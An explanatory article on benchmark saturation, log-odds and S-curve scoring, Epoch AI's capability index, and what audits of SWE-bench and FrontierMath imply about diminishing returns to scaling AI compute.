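# Benchmark Saturation, Stitched Capability Indices and the Returns to Scaling AI

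## Test scores, training compute and the question of diminishing returns

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence largely through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI models, usually from 0% to 100%. Developers train each generation of models with far more computation than the last, often tens of times more. Scores on any given benchmark tend to climb and then flatten, and people disagree about why. Extra computation may now add less capability than it used to, or the test may have become too easy to measure further gains. To measure progress beyond the range of any single test, some researchers have combined many tests into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, and used it to study how much capability each tenfold increase in computation adds.

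### What a benchmark score is

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of tasks that a model gets right. A typical benchmark is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. According to *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the best models solved about 5% of MATH when it came out in 2021, about 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. For comparison, a computer science PhD student who didn't particularly like mathematics scored around 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

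A model's percentage score depends on the test as much as on the model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that errors in a benchmark can keep the best attainable score below 100%. The score also depends on how the test is run. Aschenbrenner's figure of about 60% for the model Claude 3 Opus on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, comes from a majority vote over 32 attempts, and a single attempt could give a different number.

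Benchmark scores are an awkward measure of returns, though, because they have a minimum and a maximum. As Epoch AI explains in a plain-language summary of the same work, a bad model and a dreadful one both score 0%, and a very good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Differences in ability appear as differences in score only between these extremes. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time in that range, so each benchmark's record is too short to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

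### Why compute comes in orders of magnitude

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), gives 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so each model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. On a linear axis one metre long, with GPT-4 at the far end, GPT-3 would be 1.5 centimetres from the start and GPT-2 a fifth of a millimetre.

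So analysts count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, a hundredfold increase is two, and a threefold increase is roughly half. Ord's factor of 70 is about 1.85 orders of magnitude.

Empirical evidence also supports using logarithms. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected 77 openly available models from 21 families, a family being one design trained at several sizes. They condensed the models' benchmark results into a measure of general capability and plotted it against training compute for the models whose compute they could establish. Within families that kept to one training recipe, capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, meaning the line accounts for over nine tenths of the variation). This is encouraging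 but less decisive than the R² suggests, because open families usually come in only three to five sizes, and a straight line can easily fit so few points well.

### Effective compute

Developers also improve their algorithms and data, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the usual way to combine these efficiency gains with growth in training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the old compute for the same result, a 10²⁵ FLOP run using that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add. Aschenbrenner put growth in physical compute at about half an order of magnitude a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at another half, for a total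 of one order of magnitude a year.

The algorithmic half of that sum is very uncertain. Ho's best guess is that better software (including data) cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, or 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. Ord uses Epoch AI's figure of fourfold yearly growth in physical compute. Combining the two gives growth in effective compute of 0.9 to 2.3 orders of magnitude a year. For the same annual gain in capability, the gain per order of magnitude is therefore about two and a half times as large at the low end of that range as at the high end.

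The definition also assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so that the old and new recipes trace parallel lines on a chart of capability against log compute. But the factor may vary with scale. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

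Ruan and colleagues offer a more formal version of the idea. They estimate how many FLOP a model from a reference family, in their case Llama 2, would need to match a given model, using a straight line fitted to that family's capability and log compute. This works even for models whose makers keep the training compute secret. However, it cannot test whether returns are constant, because estimates taken from that line will show constant returns however the models perform. Testing for diminishing returns requires a measure of compute that does not depend on the capability scores.

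### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Suppose that a developer has a trustworthy measure of capability and trains four models by one recipe, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If the measure rises by 10 points at each step, returns to scale are constant. Gains of 10, 7 and 5 points would be diminishing returns, and gains of 10, 13 and 17 increasing returns. As a formula, constant returns mean

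capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

with b the same at every scale. Under diminishing returns b shrinks as compute grows.

If each tenfold increase in compute raises a score by the same amount, the returns per operation diminish steeply. The gain from an extra operation is proportional to 1/compute, so an operation added to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP adds a tenth of what it would have added at 10²⁵. Returns per dollar fall in the same way if the price of computation stays constant. Going from a $10 million run to a $100 million run costs an extra $90 million, and the next tenfold increase costs an extra $900 million for the same gain. When OpenAI released its o1 model, its chart showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line against a logarithmic axis, which Ord reads as evidence of serious diminishing returns. He makes the same criticism of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which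 halving the model's prediction error took about a million times the compute.

Everyone in the debate can accept all of this. They use "constant returns" to mean the same gain for each tenfold increase in compute, and they disagree about whether even that holds. A rising cost per point also doesn't make the spending foolish. Ord himself grants that economic value may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that a company with enough money might reach something extremely valuable before it can no longer afford to continue.

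CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that a billion-dollar version of one model would reach a pass rate of about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Actual records had already passed both figures, because users had found better ways of applying existing models. On CSET's estimate, spending a thousand times as much would add only ten percentage points to the pass rate, which seems a poor return, but it would also halve the failure rate, from 20% to 10%. It is not obvious which description is the right one.

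### The logistic curve and log-odds

The standard way of handling a score with a bottom and a top is the logistic curve,

score = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

where exp(−x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. Here x says how far a model's capability lies above or below the difficulty of the test, and it can take any value, while the score stays between 0 and 1.

| x | Score | Gain over the row above | Right answers per wrong answer |
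|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points | 7.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points | 55 |

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 2 to x. Returns measured in x are then constant, but the score rises by 38 points, then 38, then 10, and the next tenfold increase would add only about 1.5. Someone who started measuring at x = −4 would have seen a gain of 10 points followed by one of 38, and might have concluded that returns were increasing.

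*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) provides a real example of this shape. It plots pass rates against the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. The paper fits an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then sharply, then levels off at an upper limit. It describes this as saturating returns, which is accurate for the pass rate, but the shape alone cannot show whether the training method has reached its limit or the problems have become too easy.

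To undo the curve, analysts convert scores into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score/(1 − score)).

A score of 88.1% means 7.4 right answers for each wrong one, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is the x in the table. Taking this logarithm turns the S back into a straight line. Ruan and colleagues relate compute to benchmark performance in the same way, with the log-odds of a model's error linear in log compute, and credit the pattern to several earlier studies.

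Converting scores to log-odds magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.70. In the example above, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds, one lucky answer near the top would raise them as much as roughly doubling the compute. A perfect score has no finite log-odds.

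The logistic curve is also a choice, and a different S-curve would stretch the ends of the scale differently. Ho and colleagues use it as a smooth approximation to a score that rises in proportion to capability except where the test is much too hard or much too easy. Aschenbrenner says that finding consistent scaling on benchmarks is usually a matter of finding the right graph. He cites coding results from OpenAI that follow a steady trend over a millionfold range of compute when one averages the logarithm of the pass rate. He may be right, but an analyst who keeps trying transformations until the points form a straight line has partly assumed the constant returns that the line appears to show.

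### What depends on the answer

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress depend on constant returns. Aschenbrenner, for example, uses a method he calls counting the OOMs (orders of magnitude). He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he compared the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. He argued that since models improve consistently with each order, another jump of the same size should follow, perhaps to systems that can do the work of an AI researcher.

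The inference holds only if each future order of magnitude brings about as much gain as the past ones did. If each brought 20% less than the one before, the next five together would bring 2.7 times the gain of the last one instead of 5 times, little more than half the forecast jump. If each brought 10% more, they would bring 6.7 times. Aschenbrenner says that his error bars are large and that scaling might stall. His unit is harder to defend than his arithmetic, because no one can measure whether a later gain is as large as the one from "preschooler to high-schooler".

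Aschenbrenner himself expects yearly progress to slow after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep multiplying and the easy gains in chips will be gone. That slowdown could happen even if each tenfold increase in compute still brought as much progress as before.

### Two readings of a flat score, and a third possibility

Scores on a benchmark may stop rising because it has too few hard questions left to separate the best models, a condition known as saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, the older ones more often. A plateau on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is still improving.

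The rival explanation is that progress has stopped and the flat score is accurate. In *Stanford AI100 report*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reports that scaling is hitting limits, according to Stanford's long-running study of AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, spoke of a "clear possibility" of a wall, although he called a stall the less likely outcome (quoted by Landymore in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). A measured fall in the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute would be stronger evidence than Bengio's judgement about the future.

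It is also possible that no available unit can settle the matter. Tests with too few hard tasks can make an acceleration hard to confirm, just as they can hide steady progress. The research group METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, and put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so nobody knows whether the apparent speed-up was real or a statistical artefact, as Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that such units carry over to real work. He found that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths projected from benchmark results were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies.

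Even with perfect tests, whether returns diminish would depend on the unit used to measure them. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. If this held and each tenfold increase in compute added 5 points, returns would be constant in points, but each tenfold increase would add twice as many hours of task length as the one before.

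## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Akhtar and colleagues, in their study of 60 benchmarks, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, and so close together that chance could explain the differences. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. People often use "saturated" more loosely, for any benchmark with high scores.

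On a stagnated benchmark, the best score has stopped rising even though, unlike on a saturated one, there is still room for improvement. Models may have stopped getting better at that kind of task, or the test may be too small or too noisy to detect their gains. A stagnated benchmark can start to separate models again after developers change how they build them, for example by training them to use tools.

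Neither term depends on how well people do. Suppose experts score 80% on a long test and three models score 85%, 90% and 95%. All three models are past human level, but the test still ranks them. Human level is also hard to define. On MATH, it could be set at the PhD student's 40% or the gold medallist's 90%, and many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues grade benchmarks by turning the five best scores on each leaderboard into an index between 0 and 1. For example, the five best models on a hypothetical 400-question test might score 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%.

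The calculation starts with the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a score s on n questions it is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, so the 400 questions count as 20. The standard error is then 0.044 for the top model and 0.061 for the fifth. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.044² + 0.061²), or about 0.075. Dividing the actual gap by this number gives the normalised range,

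R = (0.96 − 0.92)/0.075 = 0.53,

and the index is exp(−R²) = 0.75. It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 high saturation and values from 0.9 very high, so the invented test has high saturation.

The square root is a practical choice. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the real n would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. But the result depends heavily on using the square root, as the second row of this table shows.

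| Top score | Fifth score | Questions counted | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 92% | 20 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 96% | 92% | 400 | 2.39 | 0.003 |
| 52% | 48% | 20 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Counting all 400 questions, the same scores give an index close to zero, because the gap is then 2.39 standard errors, above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for their 60 benchmarks using the full number of questions, only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well but is a poor guide to how many are saturated.

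The third row shows a different problem. It has the same four-point gap, but in the middle of the scale, and the index goes up because chance errors are largest at 50%. The formula has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so any tight cluster of top models counts as being at the ceiling, whatever their scores.

The index alone cannot distinguish a test that models have almost completely solved from one on which they have stopped improving, as two of Akhtar and colleagues' own cases show. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace questions to keep them out of training data, the five best were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, and the index is 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case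 of stagnation, but recognizing this requires looking at the scores themselves and having some independent idea of where the ceiling is.

### Findings from 60 benchmarks

Most of the 60 benchmarks came from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Akhtar and colleagues kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark that might be related to saturation, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

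Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The 29 are the "nearly half" in the paper's summary. They include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, so fewer than 29 meet the paper's full definition of saturation.

Saturation was already common among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, at 42.9%, and not much more common among those more than 60 months old, at 54.5%. The difference is too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, which gives a longer test a lower index for identical scores.

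Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. The study is observational, and the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to expert authorship. Still, the finding is plausible because experts can write questions that are hard for reasons other than odd wording.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation. This is their weakest finding, because they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. If private benchmarks saturated as often as the rest, there would be about a one in 14 chance that none of the four was saturated. Even finding none saturated would therefore have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the comparison could hardly have detected a benefit from secrecy.

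Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers in the key or test questions that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also about 20 months older on average. People have had more time to find faults in older tests, so the correlation is weak evidence that the problems cause saturation. Wrong answers in the key do, however, directly limit the score a model can get by answering correctly.

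### Why a ceiling can lie below 100%

If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong on a share f of its questions, a perfect model scores 1 − f. When 10% of the questions have this flaw, the ceiling is 90%, so a test with models clustered at 88% would be saturated even though progress on it appears to have stagnated.

A ceiling below 100% does not require any mistakes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks don't contain enough information to settle what the right output is. The statement of an arithmetic problem fixes its answer. A request for a short story doesn't, because a good story depends partly on who is reading. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

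R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before one has seen the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. (R* has no connection with the R of the saturation index.) It is 1 for the arithmetic problem and less than 1 for the story. Extra context, such as the reader's preferences, can close some of the gap, but where there is no fact about which output is best, a gap remains for every model of any size.

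As evidence, Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks of several kinds. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but it would also fit if models had stopped improving at writing, and the index cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The formula doesn't help much either, since nobody knows H(Y) for a real writing test.

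Faulty questions are easier to study because people can check them one at a time. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI checked three of the best-known coding and mathematics tests this way.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change that must pass automatic tests the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the 500 problems from a larger collection in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate, to remove faulty ones.

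Progress on the benchmark slowed over the following year and a half, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

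The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One such problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

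The 59.4% figure is the error rate among problems that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect more faults than in the benchmark as a whole. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI had earlier reviewed SWE-bench Verified and called its error rate "relatively low", which conflicts less with the 59.4% figure than it seems to. Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for it.

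If no model could pass those 82 problems, the ceiling would be about 84%, close to the best score of 80.9%. This would make a large difference when converting scores to log-odds. A score of 80.9% means about four right answers for each wrong one if all the problems are counted, and about 30 if only the passable ones are.

Scores later rose above the 84% ceiling. Vals AI's leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, listed a best score of 97.0% in September 2026, by which time the company had retired the benchmark as saturated. A score of 97.0% on 500 problems means 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had found seriously faulty.

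Part of the explanation is probably that models had seen the answers. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI also tested models from three developers, itself included, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A model that has memorized the expected answer can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. Some of the reviewers' verdicts may also have been too harsh, since a capable model can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

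Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many. The maintainers' standard is stricter than the benchmark's, but their reviews are a reason to doubt that a model scoring 97.0% has done 97.0% of the work properly.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks and reviewing them in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task with access to its code and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each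 task, and 249 were identified as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

The two routes gave broadly similar results, but they were not independent because both started from the same 286 tasks. Both counts would omit any faults that the filter missed.

A "broken" task in these audits is one where a pass or a fail is poor evidence of ability. Models may still pass it, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the ceiling of SWE-bench Pro is 70%. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was tests that check too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. About another 25% of the tasks have faults that could block a correct solution, which would put the ceiling near 75% if nobody could pass them. The best score was already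 80.3%, so models had passed some of these tasks as well.

The percentages for both coding benchmarks come from OpenAI's own audits. The company chose the problems, trained or recruited the reviewers and decided what counted as a fault, and its models compete on both tests. No outside team is known to have repeated either audit. OpenAI's published examples are convincing, and anyone can inspect them because the underlying code is public, but a few examples cannot confirm a rate of 59.4% or 30%.

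### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, divided into Tiers 1 to 3 and a much harder Tier 4. Models submit a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, and a program compares it with the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

Faults had already been found one at a time. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One error was in the grading program and the other was in the problem statement. The tier has about 50 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

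In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Human reviewers then went through the set, and the corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The share was slightly lower in Tier 4 (19 of 50) than in the easier tiers (128 of 300).

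The correction gives better evidence of a lowered ceiling than either coding audit, because Epoch AI could compare scores before and after. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar. So the errors had lowered every model's score, and some of the apparent lack of mathematical ability was a fault of the test. A benchmark with many errors may still rank models in roughly the right order while giving a wrong impression of how far they are from the top.

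The 42% is again the auditor's own figure, and this time the auditor, Epoch AI, also built the benchmark. An organisation has little reason to exaggerate the errors in its own product, which makes the number more believable, but outsiders can hardly check it. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, and nobody else can see the rest except OpenAI, which funded the work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4 before the correction.

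### Screening for faults without reading every question

Audits like these take several experts per problem, and most benchmarks will never get one. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, propose a way to find suspicious questions that requires less expert time. They rank six models from weak to strong, have each answer every question 20 times, and flag questions where stronger models do worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern because stronger models tend to give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

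With three different line-ups of models, the method flagged between 4% and 8% of the questions in MATH and between 48% and 58% of those in GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. A flag shows only that the models' results ran in an unexpected order, which can happen on a sound question if it contains a trap that catches stronger models but not weaker ones. The share of flagged questions also depends on the line-up, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ranged from 4% to 28%. The GPQA figure would be alarming if every flag were an error, particularly as Akhtar and colleagues list no documented faults for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same benchmark. Hu and colleagues treat the flags as a list of questions for people to read.

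## When a flattening score hides steady progress, and when it does not

Even on a benchmark with no faulty questions, scores cannot rise above 100%. People who believe AI is still improving steadily often use this limit to explain a flat score. Their reasoning, the ceiling argument, has two premises: that a benchmark score follows an S-curve as capability rises, and that capability rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. If both are true, each tenfold increase adds less to the score than the one before once the score has passed the middle of its range, even though the models keep improving at the same rate.

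A flat score near the ceiling is compatible with steady progress, but it doesn't show that progress is steady, because the score would also be flat there if progress had slowed or stopped.

### How quickly a score should flatten

The ECI uses the logistic curve with x = α(C − D), as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability in ECI points, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that point.

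Write s for the score. The derivative of s with respect to x is

exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x))² = s(1 − s),

because 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is s and exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)) is 1 − s. Each point of capability changes x by α, so a small gain in capability raises the score at a rate of

α × s(1 − s) per point.

The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. The same small improvement therefore adds nearly three times as much to the score at 50% as at 90%, and 25 times as much as at 99%.

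Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds b points of capability. The score then rises at a rate of αb × s(1 − s) per tenfold increase. Diminishing returns mean that b falls, but near the ceiling s(1 − s) is so close to zero that the score hardly moves whatever b is.

Epoch AI's own example compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and the other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Putting the rounded parameters into the formula gives these expected scores:

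| ECI | ARC-AGI | Gain in points | WeirdML | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 24.3% | | 39.4% | |
| 150 | 72.4% | 48 | 59.1% | 20 |
| 160 | 95.5% | 23 | 76.3% | 17 |
| 170 | 99.4% | 4 | 87.7% | 11 |

Capability rises by 10 points in every row. Judged by ARC-AGI alone, progress would seem to have nearly ended by 170, while on WeirdML it would seem to have slowed only mildly. A benchmark whose problems vary more widely in difficulty has a shallower slope, so it flattens later but separates similar models less sharply.

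The same formula can make slowing progress look like acceleration. Suppose a developer's models improve from 130 to 140 ECI points, and then to 147. Their expected ARC-AGI scores are 4%, 24% and 58%. The score rises by 20 percentage points and then by 34, even though the second gain in capability is 30% smaller than the first. A steep rise in the lower half of a benchmark is therefore no better evidence of increasing returns than a plateau in the upper half is of diminishing returns.

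With constant returns, the gains grow until the score reaches 50% and shrink after that. A score that levels off at 30% needs another explanation, unless the highest achievable score is far below 100%. The benchmark may not follow a logistic curve. If half of its questions were easy and the other half extremely hard, the score would stay near 50% for a long time while models improved enough to answer the hard ones.

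### Do scores follow an S-curve in compute?

In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) compared models' benchmark scores with their estimated training compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP struggled to beat random guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of the MATH benchmark, it rose by about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

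The flat start and later rise on GPQA Diamond look like the lower half of an S-curve. But a fixed gain in percentage points cannot continue for long. At 12 points per tenfold increase, a model starting at the 25% expected from guessing would pass 100% after a little over six such increases.

A logistic curve is a more plausible extrapolation. If the 17-point gain on MATH Level 5 applies to the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase roughly doubles the number of right answers per wrong answer. A model at 50% would rise to 67%, one at 90% to about 95%, and one at 99% to 99.5%.

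Even the 12 and 17 points do not isolate the effect of compute. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute. Comparing a large new model with a small old one therefore attributes some gains from better methods to compute, while comparing a small new model with a large old one hides some of the gain from compute. The data also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates, so there is least evidence at the top of the curve, where a ceiling would appear.

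Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used far more data: about 5,000 existing results and over 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. They studied how well the best models do at a given level of pre-training compute, which is the compute used in the main stage of training, before developers refine the model for use. For each benchmark they estimated a boundary that only 2% of models exceed, so the many badly tuned models on public leaderboards have little effect on the result.

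They fitted several kinds of boundary to the models of one period and tested them on the models of the next. An S-curve in log compute missed the intended share of models by 2.2 percentage points on average. A more flexible rising curve missed by 2.4 points, a step function by 2.8 and a boundary that did not depend on compute by 3.6. On GPQA Diamond, an S-curve also fitted frontier models of known compute about as well as the flexible curve did.

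This is good evidence that the S-curve describes the data, but weaker evidence for the ceiling argument. As with the reinforcement-learning curves discussed earlier, we cannot tell from the shape alone whether the models or the tests have reached a limit, especially because Zhang and colleagues let their curve level off at any height up to 100%.

### Harder tests of the same skill

If scores on an easy benchmark have flattened because models can already solve nearly all of its problems, scores on a harder benchmark of the same skill should still be rising. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. It has collected scores on three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. GSM8K, the set of school problems, is the easiest. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students. The third test is FrontierMath, and its scores are for Tiers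 1 to 3 before the 2026 correction.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | February 2025 | | 58% | 3% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K but solved almost none of the competition problems. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 scored near the maximum on the competition problems but much lower on the harder FrontierMath. From o3 to GPT-5, the FrontierMath score nearly tripled, while the competition score rose by only 7 points, which could look like a slowdown on its own.

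The same happened on FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, after the correction, Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly 88%, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% for that model, which means it left about one problem unsolved on this small test.

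The correction explains some of the rise but cannot explain most of it. Even if GPT-5 Pro had been wrongly marked as failing all 19 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed, its score would have been only about 50%. OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't fully explain the rise either. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI and three of the others, which is a quarter of the hidden problems and about a tenth of the rest. A score of 98% also requires solving nearly all the hidden problems.

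ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original ARC-AGI puzzles, has a similar record. No system on public leaderboards scored above 5% in early 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% in December of that year, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. The gain was at least 49 points in 2025 and 42 in 2026. In log-odds, it was at least 3.1 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, so there is little sign of a slowdown as scores approached 100%.

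These records are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress had stopped. A developer's score on unpublished research problems could not have risen from 13% to 98% if its new models were no better than the old ones. But progress may have been narrower than the scores suggest, because mathematics and puzzles have answers that a program can check, and developers can train for such tasks more easily than for most others.

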